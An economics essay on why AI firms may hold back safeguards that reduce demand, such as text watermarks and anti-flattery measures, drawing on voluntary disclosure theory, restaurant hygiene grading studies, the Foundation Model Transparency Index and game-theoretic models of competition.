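# When firms deploy safety tools that reduce demand for their own product

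## What it means for a safeguard to reduce demand

Some safety measures, such as watermarks for AI-written text, cost a company money and also drive away customers. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes an essay one word at a time, choosing each from several plausible options. A watermark shifts those choices slightly to form a hidden statistical pattern that a detector can recognise. A teacher with the detector can find out that a student handed in the chatbot's work, so students who use the chatbot this way have a reason to stop or to switch to one without a watermark. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had working prototypes by 2024 (Willison, 2024) but held them back. TechSpot reported that this may have been because a release could hurt sales.

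A demand-reducing safeguard is a safety measure that lowers use or sales of the product it protects. This loss is separate from the costs of building and running the measure. A text watermark fits the definition even if the text stays as good as before, because it limits what a customer can safely do with the text. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, now watermarks text, and its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) states that the method has no practical effect on quality and that readers cannot see the difference. The size of the loss therefore depends on who has the detector. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic has opened its detector to select enterprises and plans to widen access over time. Until teachers have it, Anthropic should lose little of its homework business to the watermark.

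Most safety spending does not reduce demand for the product. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike sorts the costs of making an AI system behave as intended into money spent on development, lost performance, and delay before release. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model trained on human feedback, had cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3 itself. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, so the safety work raised demand in that case.

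A safeguard that only slows the product is a more borderline case, because a firm can usually make up for the slowdown by paying for more computing. If a safer model must write two answers and keep the better one to match the old model's performance, it needs twice the computing, which Leike counts as a 100% tax. A firm that pays for the extra computing keeps its customers. But extra computing can't win back students who want undetectable essays, and the better a watermark works, the more of those students it drives away.

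Economic models of AI safety often cover only the first kind of cost. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty from imperfect training, and β is how quickly more data shrinks that penalty. More safety training means fewer accidents, lower costs and so higher sales. Tsoy assumes outright that extra safety investment never makes the model less useful, and counts refusing to assist with misconduct among the properties the model covers. That is reasonable for a travel agency. It fails for a product that some customers buy for the misconduct.

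### Four ways demand falls

A safeguard can remove a use that customers want, whether that use is dishonest, like the student's, or legitimate. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter limits than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and Leike reports that the limits got in the way of some legitimate work and that the two rivals saw wider adoption. The products also differed in other respects, so Leike treats this as only a correlation. Better engineering can reduce the loss from blocking the wrong requests, but not the loss from blocking the right ones. Labels can also reduce sales to customers with nothing to hide, such as advertisers. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Uuk (2026) reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge cites evidence that engagement with media drops significantly once people know that AI made it.

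Other safeguards make the product less absorbing without removing any functions. A chatbot that flatters its users less, or suggests a break after an hour, still answers the same questions, but people may come back less often. Firms track how much people use a product as engagement, which they measure by sessions, time spent, messages or return visits.

Some safeguards reduce demand by excluding customers. An age limit shuts out children and drives away some adults who would rather leave than prove their age, and a firm may also refuse to serve certain governments or industries. These safeguards lose the firm a few customers entirely, whereas making a chatbot less flattering slightly reduces how much many customers use it.

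Finally, a firm can delay or withhold a release. As Leike points out, with each day of delay the firm gives up sales to customers who would have paid for the less safe version. The cost of a delay depends on how soon the product would have become outdated. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that the leading model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models, typically kept first place for only a few months. A three-month safety review could therefore use up most of a model's time in first place.

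### What counts as voluntary

Adoption is voluntary when no law in force requires it, even if lawsuits, expected laws or public pressure are pushing the company to act. A company that introduces an age limit after parents sue has acted voluntarily in this sense.

A voluntary safeguard can become compulsory within months. AI companies' efforts to mark their models' output were largely voluntary until August 2026, according to Politico reporting that Uuk summarises. Then the EU's AI Act began to require machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), systems that came to market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, and older ones by 2 December.

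Safeguards are also called voluntary when firms have little choice about adopting them. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the code as voluntary, and companies may decline to sign it, but the code sets out steps for meeting a duty that binds them either way. ACS Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have all agreed to the rules. A student therefore gains less than before by switching among the five.

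Going further than the law requires does not prove restraint either, because a firm may have an engineering reason for doing so. Anthropic says in New Atlas' *Claude will now watermark all content generated using its tools* that it watermarks text worldwide because it has no durable way yet to confine the watermark to one region. OpenAI faces the same law but started its text watermark with users in the EU in October 2026, according to the editing service Vappingo.

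Early compliance differs from pre-emption, which is voluntary restraint meant to prevent a stricter law. A firm that adopts a safeguard now because it expects a law to require it next year gives up one year of sales, since it would have lost the later ones anyway. A firm that hopes to prevent the law may give up sales for as long as the safeguard lasts, in exchange for milder rules.

### Where lost customers go, and for how long

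Lost use either moves to a rival's product or disappears, and diversion is the share that moves. Competition authorities use the same idea to assess mergers. The US Department of Justice's *Evaluating Competition Among Firms* defines a diversion ratio as the share of one product's lost sales that a second product would gain after a change in terms, such as a higher price. It notes that similar methods apply when terms other than price get worse. Adding an unwelcome safeguard worsens a product's terms in this way.

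A firm loses the same margin whether a customer goes to a rival or gives up chatbots altogether. But diversion, the share of lost customers who go to rivals, determines how much the safeguard improves safety. If three quarters of the students who leave a watermarked chatbot take their homework to an unmarked one, teachers gain little. Diversion also determines how much the firm would lose if its rivals adopted the safeguard too, since customers who would have switched would have less reason to. *Watermarking is a no go*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, says that effective watermarking technology exists but financial incentives in a competitive market stand in the way of its use.

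Many chatbot users could switch quickly. *Beyond Search* (Firullo, 2026) analysed a panel in which about half the participants used language models, and about 40% of those used more than one. Businesses seem less ready to switch. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using several models rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms put more than 90% of their use into a single model. New models in Anthropic's Sonnet family drew demand mainly from earlier Sonnet models and took little from rivals.

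Neither study measures what happens when a product gets worse, but the six-hour outage of Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp on 4 October 2021 is a closer case. *User Behavior in Digital Markets* (Valet, 2026) used minute-by-minute records from 11,864 people in the United States and 2,420 in Spain to track how they spent their time. For every minute lost on the three services, Americans spent only 0.07 minutes more on other social media and 0.06 more on other messaging apps. The Spanish figures were 0.11 and 0.12. Much of the lost time was not spent on any digital service. Total device use over the six hours fell by 19 minutes per person in the United States, or 13%, and by 6 minutes in Spain. People who already used an alternative moved to it at roughly ten or more times the rate of those who did not.

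By that measure, diversion was low. But people probably expected Meta's services to return, and in the United States they turned to substitutes mainly in the second half of the outage, so a permanent change could send more of them to rivals. An outage also affects every user, while a safeguard mainly drives away those who were already close to leaving. Diversion could well be higher among chatbot users, because so many of them are already familiar with a second chatbot.

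The first week's loss may also differ from the lasting one. Users may dislike a new limit at first and then get used to it, or they may try a rival and stay. Both seem to have happened in early 2026, when a boycott known as "QuitGPT" followed OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at all-time low* reports that Claude's share of AI-referred website visits rose from 0.92% in January to 2.91% in March, with a weekly peak of 3.6%, then slipped to 2.66% in April, which left most of the gain in place. After the Meta outage, the services were back within hours, but the heaviest users' share of time on them kept falling relative to light users' over the next four weeks.

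### The profit test

A firm that cares only about profit should adopt a demand-reducing safeguard if the liability it avoids, the reputation it gains and the regulation it averts are together worth at least the margin it loses plus the cost of building the safeguard. In symbols, with every term in dollars per year:

L + R + G ≥ M + C

L is the fall in expected legal costs. R is the extra profit from customers, staff or investors who value the safeguard, and G is the value of avoiding or softening a law. M is the profit lost because customers use the product less, and C is the cost of building and running the safeguard, spread over its life.

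A hypothetical firm has 50 million customers, each worth a margin of $5 a month. A safeguard drives away 4% of them, or 2 million people. At $60 a year each, M is $120 million. The firm also faces a 5% chance each year of losing a $2 billion judgment, and the safeguard cuts that chance to 1%. The expected cost of the judgment falls from $100 million to $20 million, so L is $80 million. Adoption pays only if reputation and averted regulation are worth another $40 million plus the cost of building the safeguard. A modest error in the estimate of lost demand can reverse the decision. If the safeguard drove away 2.5% of customers instead of 4%, M would be $75 million, and the avoided liability alone would cover it.

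The result also depends on how many customers go to rivals and how long the loss lasts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1.5 million of the 2 million leave only because a rival sells the same product without the safeguard. If all rivals adopted it together, the firm would lose 500,000 customers and $30 million a year, and would come out $50 million ahead before building costs. Or suppose the firm acts alone but the loss shrinks from 4% to 1% after the first year. The safeguard loses money in the first year, but over two years the firm gives up $150 million and avoids $160 million in expected liability.

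Reduced use can lower or raise a firm's profit, depending on how the firm makes money. Tsoy distinguishes flat subscriptions from fees per token, the word fragments by which providers meter text. In both cases, the cost of running the model rises with every token. Under per-token fees, fewer messages bring in less revenue. A subscriber who chats less pays the same and costs less to serve, so a less absorbing chatbot can raise profit until the subscriber cancels. A service funded by advertising lacks this protection, because less time on the service leaves less room for advertisements.

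The test also leaves out any harm that nobody makes the firm pay for. Outsiders can seldom prove whether a firm passed, because R and G are hard to observe and a generous estimate of either can make almost any adoption look profitable. The test is more useful for comparing cases in which one term changes and the others stay roughly constant.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how firms behave when they face this choice. Economic theory can predict what a profit-seeking firm would do, but the answer can change with the assumptions. Independent experiments measure how much a safeguard reduces use, though usually over a short period and among people whose friends keep using the product as before. Companies' own A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users, are larger and more realistic, but outsiders see only those that are published, leaked or revealed in lawsuits.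 Statistical studies of self-regulation in chemicals and forestry follow many firms for years, but the firms chose whether to join, so those that joined may already have differed from those that didn't. Court and company records preserve what managers wrote about lost sales at the time, but lawsuits tend to follow harm, so the records are most informative about firms that held safeguards back. Recent AI cases are the closest to the question, but there are few of them. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, also warns that in case studies of this market, some other event in the same weeks may have changed demand.

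## Voluntary disclosure theory and its tests

Customers can reward a firm for a safeguard only if they can tell that the firm has it. In the profit test, that reward is part of R, the extra profit from people who value the safeguard. But outsiders can rarely judge safety for themselves. A diner can't see into a restaurant's kitchen, and a parent choosing a chatbot for a child can't measure how often it flatters its users. The firm usually knows more, so R depends on whether firms reveal what they know when no law makes them.

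In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that every firm except the worst will reveal its quality, because buyers take silence as a sign of low quality. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked in practice, a firm that made its product safer could count on customers finding out, and regulators would have little need to require firms to disclose safety information.

### How unravelling works

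Suppose many firms sell a product, and the quality of their products is spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost, for example with a test report that buyers can check. A firm may stay silent but can't lie. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

If every firm stays silent, buyers expect average quality and pay 0.5. A firm with quality 0.9 then loses 0.4 on every sale, so it publishes its report, and so does every other firm above 0.5. The silent firms now range from 0 to 0.5. Buyers realise this and pay them only 0.25. A firm with quality 0.4 benefited from silence when the price was 0.5, but now it gains by publishing, as does every firm above 0.25. The price for silent firms falls to 0.125, then to 0.0625, and so on towards zero.

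The process can't stop partway. If all firms below some positive cut-off t stayed silent, buyers would pay them t/2, and a firm just below t could nearly double its price by publishing, so only a cut-off of zero is stable. If firms and buyers reason this through, they can skip the rounds, and every firm above zero discloses at once.

The argument holds only if disclosure is free and believable, and if buyers know that the firm has the information, notice when it doesn't disclose it, and draw the right conclusion. Buyers must also want the quality being disclosed, which matters a great deal for safeguards that some customers dislike.

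### Why some firms stay silent

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 added a cost of disclosure, c. It might be an auditor's fee, or the profit a firm loses when rivals learn from what it publishes. A firm with quality q now keeps q − c if it discloses. If every firm below t stays silent, silence earns t/2, and the firm exactly at the cut-off must do equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

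With a disclosure cost of 0.1, only firms with quality above 0.2 disclose. With a cost of 0.3, only those above 0.6 do, and at 0.5 or more nobody does. The cut-off is twice the cost because each firm that stays silent raises the average quality of the silent group, which makes silence more attractive to the next firm.

This also weakens the incentive to become safer. Suppose disclosure costs 0.2, so the cut-off is 0.4 and silent firms sell at 0.2. A firm that adopts a safeguard and improves from 0.1 to 0.3 would keep only 0.1 if it disclosed, so it stays silent and sells at 0.2, as it did before. It earns more only if it improves past 0.4.

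Silence is also easier to excuse when some firms have nothing to reveal. Ronald Dye showed this in 1985. Suppose half the firms have never tested their product, and buyers can't tell them from firms that have tested it and disliked the result. The untested half has an average quality of 0.5. The tested firms that stay silent lie below t and average t/2. Buyers pay the average of this mixed group, and again the firm at the cut-off must be indifferent:

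(½ × ½ + ½ × t × t/2) / (½ + ½ × t) = t

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, which gives t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A tested firm with quality 0.3 therefore keeps quiet and sells at 0.41. Such silence lowers the price of untested firms, which also sell at 0.41 although they are worth 0.5 on average. Even if only a tenth of firms had not tested, tested firms below about 0.24 would still say nothing.

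### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

Firms decide how much to learn about their products' risks, which complicates the obvious remedy of a law that makes them publish whatever they know. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can pay to study these risks, and compare voluntary disclosure with a rule that every firm must publish what it finds.

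In the example above, a firm that tests under a duty to publish expects to sell at 0.5, because its result could fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A firm that doesn't test also sells at 0.5, because buyers know it isn't hiding anything, so testing gains it nothing. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that tests sells at its true quality if that exceeds 0.41 and at 0.41 otherwise, which averages 0.59. A firm that doesn't test gets 0.41. The test is therefore worth about 0.17, and any firm that can run it for less will do so. Half of that value comes from being able to withhold a bad result, and half from avoiding buyers' suspicion of firms that disclose nothing.

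In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, testing has some value to a firm even under a duty to publish, because the firm can adjust its price to what it learns. But the value is always lower than under voluntary disclosure. Under the duty, buyers see everything firms know, but firms know less. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either regime can be better for society, and they could find no simple rule for telling which is. The advantage of voluntary disclosure is that more firms test, and some of them discover and publish good news that would otherwise have stayed unknown.

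If regulators could also dictate the testing, the problem would disappear, and a duty to publish would clearly be desirable. In practice, regulators know too little to dictate it well. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of US bicycle makers, who must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but do not have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

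Liability changes the result only when it is strict, meaning that a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation stop caring about the risk, so a disclosure requirement makes no difference, and the firm still wants to know its risk to set its price. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it took less care than the legal standard. Firms then meet that standard and escape liability, buyers bear the remaining harm, and firms again have an incentive not to test. The strict-liability result depends on full compensation, which is hard to imagine for a death or for years of dependence on a chatbot.

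### Do people read silence as bad news?

A laboratory experiment can remove disclosure costs and untested firms to isolate how people respond to silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) gave some players, the senders, private information that they could reveal or withhold. Other players, the receivers, then acted on what they had or had not seen. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts, but many receivers trusted silence too much. Senders who expected trusting receivers withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average, so they had good reason to withhold.

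The excess trust appeared when receivers got no repeated feedback on their guesses. Many real buyers don't get such feedback either. For example, someone who picks a chatbot whose developer has published no safety results may never learn what the results would have been.

A few trusting buyers are enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose a quarter of buyers assume any silent firm is of average quality, the rest reason correctly, and the price reflects the mix. The cut-off then satisfies t = ¼ × ½ + ¾ × t/2, which gives t = 0.2. A fifth of firms stay silent even though disclosure is free and every firm knows its own quality.

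*The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) found a similar result for salad dressing. Makers could choose whether to print a nutrition label until the US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made labels compulsory on most foods. Mathios combined label information with supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. Before it, every low-fat dressing had a label, but most of the fattier ones did not. Unravelling had therefore begun with the healthiest products, as the theory predicts, but had not continued through the rest. Fat content still varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, and the fattiest lost a significant share of their sales once they had to carry labels. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled dressings, they would have learned nothing new from the labels, and sales should not have fallen.

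Nutrition labels reduced demand for fatty dressings, which also explains why manufacturers added the labels only when the law required it.

### Hygiene grades in restaurants

The salad dressing case shows which firms disclose, but it is weaker evidence on whether disclosure makes firms improve. A rule in Los Angeles County came closer to testing that. In November 1997, a local television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection grade on a card in the window, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, so the main change was that diners could now see the result.

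Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, using inspection records and confidential sales tax data. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%, apparently because customers could now see cleanliness and reward it.

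Voluntary and compulsory display could also be compared within the county, because its 88 incorporated cities could each choose when to adopt the rule. In cities that had not yet adopted it, restaurants still received a card but did not have to display it. Hygiene improved almost as much there as where display was compulsory. That looks like unravelling, given a standard card that everybody understands. But Jin and Leslie warn that restaurants may have been preparing for a rule they expected soon. In that case the improvement was early compliance, and we could not infer from it what restaurants do when no law is coming.

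Higher scores might also have reflected more lenient inspectors. To rule that out, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital records and found 20% fewer admissions for food-related illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, counted nearly 30 jurisdictions that had since introduced restaurant grades, and the hospital finding came up in 61% of the policy debates they identified. They set out to build on that finding while designing a trial for Seattle, but found that it did not hold up.

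Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that a salmonella outbreak had raised illness in Southern California before Los Angeles introduced the cards, so some of the later fall there was the outbreak fading. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, maintained that admissions fell relative to California as a whole, but reported that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too.

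Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so it is still reasonable to think that visible grades changed what diners paid for. The evidence that kitchens became safer is now weaker, because the hospital data were the main check on lenient grading.

Maricopa County in Arizona offers a more direct test of voluntary disclosure. Since October 2011, inspectors have asked the manager, before the inspection starts, whether the restaurant wants a letter grade that the county will post online. Disclosure is free and the county vouches for the grade, so the theory predicts that nearly everyone will agree. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) examined about 65,000 inspections and found that only 58% led to a posted grade. Of the restaurants that declined, 49% would have earned an A.

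The broad pattern still follows the theory, since A restaurants disclosed more often than Bs, and Bs more often than Cs and Ds. But among the As, the cleanest were less likely to disclose than those that only just qualified. Bederson and colleagues think that some of the best restaurants, which also had better reviews on Yelp, stayed out of the scheme to set themselves apart from places that seemed eager to prove something, which they call countersignalling. Some of the non-disclosure may have simpler explanations. The owner may have been out when the inspector called, and a restaurant that did nothing got no grade. The detailed inspection results were also online, so diners could work out the grade with some effort, although probably few did.

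How visible the information is seems to matter as much as whether it is public. *Digitizing Disclosure* studied what happened in San Francisco when the review site Yelp began to show restaurants' hygiene scores. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. Yelp then added an alert to the low scorers' pages, and purchase intentions fell by a further 9%, although the alert mostly repeated in stronger terms what the score already implied. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to receive a second. A firm that must disclose unwelcome information can therefore still protect much of its demand by putting it where few customers look.

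### What AI developers reveal

An AI developer discloses the quality of its own product when it publishes how often its model gives dangerous instructions or agrees with a user who is wrong. Voluntary disclosure theory should therefore apply, and a developer with good results should want to publish them.

The broadest record of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. It scores companies on 100 pieces of information about how they build their main model, the model itself, and what happens after release. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies.

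| Company or group | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs (average) | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba (average) | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney and xAI (average) | 15 |
| xAI and Midjourney (each) | 14 |
| All 13 companies (average) | 41 |

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the fall to 41 came from a harder test, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several items stricter and added new ones. But companies also became less forthcoming. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% the year before, and some withdrew information they had once given. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still among the top three. A company that stops publishing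 something presumably expects few customers to hold it against them, or has found that it has more to lose by publishing than it used to.

Unravelling should begin at the top, with the best firms separating themselves from the rest. But five of the largest AI developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all landed in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney share no information about the risks of their models or any steps they take to reduce them, so even the penalty for a very low score can't be large for every company.

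The type of customer appears to matter. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than those that sell to consumers or to both, and they took the top three places. Corporate buyers may have staff who read the documentation and ask about the gaps, and unravelling depends on that kind of scepticism. But the comparison covers only four business-focused companies, which differ from the rest in many other ways. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also scored slightly higher than non-signatories, so joining a programme may carry a little information about a company.

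Companies say least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects, a pattern that fits the reasons for silence fairly well. Details of training data could help rivals and copyright holders who want to sue. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, so the disclosure cost c could be very large here. Developers may stay silent about their models' effects on the economy partly because they have not measured them, as in Dye's model.

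Companies publish more about their tests for capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and a model trained on those questions can score well without being more capable. This undermines the assumption that buyers can check what a firm tells them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Developers that let outside assessors see confidential material can substantially influence the timing and scope of the work and what the assessors publish.

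Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The lowest matches the best current practice. Only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two are not yet feasible. Until buyers can tell a thorough safety report from a selective one, a developer with excellent results gains less by publishing them, because a developer with mediocre results can publish a report that looks much the same.

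The index can't show whether developers that don't disclose have worse products. It measures openness, including on matters such as energy use that have little to do with chatbot safety, and a company with a low score may still have a careful safety team. Outsiders also have no record of what the AI companies left out comparable to those in the earlier studies, where Mathios could eventually read the fat content of the unlabelled dressings and anyone in Maricopa could look up the violations of a restaurant that had declined a grade.

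Governments are starting to require some of this information. Wan and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. By Polinsky and Shavell's argument, such laws may discourage research if they cover only what a company already knows. For example, a developer that must publish any evidence that its chatbot makes lonely users more dependent has a reason not to study the question. A law that also specifies which studies to run avoids this problem, provided that lawmakers keep up with the technology better than regulators did with the bicycle brake rule.

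### When a safeguard discloses what the customer did

A text watermark also reveals information, but about the customer. The diners who read the A in a restaurant's window pay for the meal themselves, whereas a teacher reads the watermark in an essay written by a chatbot that the student or the student's family pays for.

A student who wants to pass off a chatbot's essays as original has no reason to think worse of the chatbot for lacking a watermark. A teacher may well disapprove, but that doesn't reduce sales if the teacher isn't a customer. Nothing therefore starts the chain of falling prices that forces firms to reveal their quality. OpenAI surveyed its own users about watermarking, which shows that it expected the reaction to come from them.

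For these customers, the unravelling argument works in reverse. The maker of a chatbot without a watermark gains by advertising that fact, and students grow suspicious of any company that won't say whether it marks its text. Eventually everyone may know which chatbots use watermarks, and those chatbots may lose customers. The same holds for any safeguard that paying customers dislike, such as an age check or a filter that blocks too much. Disclosure therefore helps a safeguard only if enough buyers want it.

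Many safeguards attract some customers and put off others. Test results on flattery describe the firm's own product, as a restaurant's hygiene score does, but customers may want different results. A parent who pays for a teenager's subscription may look for a chatbot that flatters less and is easier to stop using, while an adult who enjoys the flattery may see a low flattery score as a reason to choose another product. Whether publishing the results raises or lowers demand then depends on which group spends more.

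Unravelling could in principle take place among students, because honest students want teachers to believe them. If every chatbot marked its text and the detector never erred, the absence of a mark would prove that no chatbot wrote the essay. But this proof weakens quickly when some chatbots leave no mark. Suppose students used a chatbot for 30 of 100 essays, 18 of them with a marked chatbot and 12 with an unmarked one. The teacher catches 18, and 12 of the 82 remaining essays, or 15%, were also written by a chatbot. Now suppose two thirds of the students who used the marked chatbot switch to an unmarked one. The teacher catches only 6, and 24 of the other 94 essays, or 26%, were written by a chatbot. That is close to the 30% the teacher would have assumed without a watermark, so an honest student gains little from submitting an essay without a mark.

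The incentives change when the buyer wants detection. A school that buys chatbot licences for all its pupils can insist on a watermark and access to the detector, and it can treat a supplier's silence about them as a bad sign. Unravelling can then push suppliers towards disclosure, as the theory usually predicts, and the watermark may win a supplier more contracts than it loses. However, the school's choice covers only the chatbot it pays for, and a pupil can still write an essay at home with a different one.

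## Models of safety choices under competition

A school that insists on a watermark will buy from a supplier that offers one. When customers don't insist, as most don't, how much a firm loses by adopting a safeguard that reduces demand depends heavily on whether its rivals adopt it too. Economists analyse such choices as games, in which each firm's profit depends on what all the firms do.

### Two firms and one safeguard

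Suppose two firms sell similar chatbots and each earns $100 million a year. Legislators are considering a harsh law but will drop it if both firms adopt a certain safeguard. The table gives invented profits in millions of dollars a year.

| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Firm adopts | 103 each | 70 for the firm, 125 for the rival |
| Firm does not adopt | 125 for the firm, 70 for the rival | 100 each |

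These figures could arise if the safeguard makes customers worth $5 million to each firm give up chatbots altogether, while customers worth another $25 million leave only if they can switch to a chatbot without the safeguard. A firm that adopts alone loses both groups and falls to $70 million, while its rival gains $25 million. If both adopt, nobody has a reason to switch, so each firm loses only $5 million and gains $8 million from avoiding the law.

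If the rival adopts, the firm earns 103 by adopting too and 125 by holding out. If the rival doesn't adopt, the firm earns 70 by adopting and 100 by holding out. Holding out earns more in both cases, by 22 or 30. The rival reasons the same way, so neither adopts and each earns 100, although each would earn 103 if both adopted. A promise to adopt together doesn't solve this, because each firm gains 22 by breaking it.

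Diversion causes most of the problem. If the customers who would switch were worth only $2 million, a lone adopter would earn $93 million and its rival $102 million. A firm whose rival had adopted would then do better to follow, earning $103 million instead of $102 million, so joint adoption would be stable without outside pressure. But neither firm would want to go first, because adopting alone would still cost it $7 million.

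### What a penalty changes

Now suppose a firm that holds out pays a penalty. An insurer might charge it more, large customers might leave, or a trade association might expel it for breaking the association's code. (A government fine would make adoption compulsory.)

A penalty below 22 changes nothing. At 26, a firm whose rival adopts earns 103 by adopting and 99 by holding out, so joint adoption is stable. But a firm whose rival holds out earns 70 by adopting and 74 by holding out, so joint refusal is also stable. The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With a penalty of 26, a firm should adopt only if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to adopt. That threshold is 75% with a penalty of 24 and 25% with a penalty of 28. Above 30, adopting is better whatever the rival does. The penalties of 22 and 30 differ by the $8 million a firm gains from avoiding the law,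 which it receives only if both firms adopt.

Firms that compete repeatedly can sustain a safeguard without a penalty for dropping it. Suppose both firms keep the safeguard until one cheats, after which both abandon it for good. Cheating brings in an extra 22 for one year and then costs 3 a year indefinitely, so it is unprofitable if the firm discounts future profits at less than about 14% a year. If the rival needs two years to notice, the limit drops to about 7%. Cooperation should therefore be easier on a watermark, which a rival with a detector can check in minutes, than on flattery, which is harder to measure.

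Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave an early statement of this problem for AI. They called it a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off cooperating but each expects to gain by not doing so. Their payoff table uses letters instead of the numbers above, and they derive five conditions for cooperation from it. In the game above, a firm is more willing to adopt if it trusts its rival to adopt as well, if either payoff from adopting (103 or 70) rises, or if either payoff from not adopting (125 or 100) falls.

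Askell and her co-authors focused mainly on speed, because a company that spends longer on testing may lose the advantages of being first. They also counted the revenue a company gives up when it declines to build something lucrative, such as a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties. They asked why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race each other to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI, where customers can't easily judge the risk and much of the harm falls on other people. They also warned that very rapid progress would make competition more like a one-off game, which removes the benefit of repeated dealings.

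They acknowledged that being first may not be worth much, in which case companies have less reason to cut corners. Seven years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes the trade-off as a possibility, saying that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages". It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that little evidence shows how well these work in the long run.

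### When a safer product displaces the firm's own sales

A firm with no close rival has a different reason to hold back, because a new product can take sales from its old one. Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared a monopolist with an outside inventor who licenses an invention to a competitive industry. Suppose buyers want 100 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 60 to make. The monopolist does best by selling 20 units at 80, for a profit of 400. If an invention cuts the unit cost to 10, the monopolist can sell 45 units at 55 and earn 2,025, so the invention is worth 1,625 to it.

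In a competitive industry, firms were selling at cost and earning no profit. An inventor can charge them a royalty of 45 a unit, which brings the price to the same 55, and collect the full 2,025. The difference of 400 is the profit the monopolist was already making. According to Shapiro's *Competition and Innovation* (2012), Jean Tirole later named this the replacement effect because the monopolist only replaces itself.

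The same reasoning applies to a safer product. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from a chatbot that flatters its users, and could also sell a less flattering one to parents. The new chatbot would earn $60 million a year, but $50 million of that would come from families who now pay for the old one. The company would gain only $10 million, while a newcomer selling the same product would gain the full $60 million. If the product costs $30 million a year to run, only the newcomer would profit from launching it.

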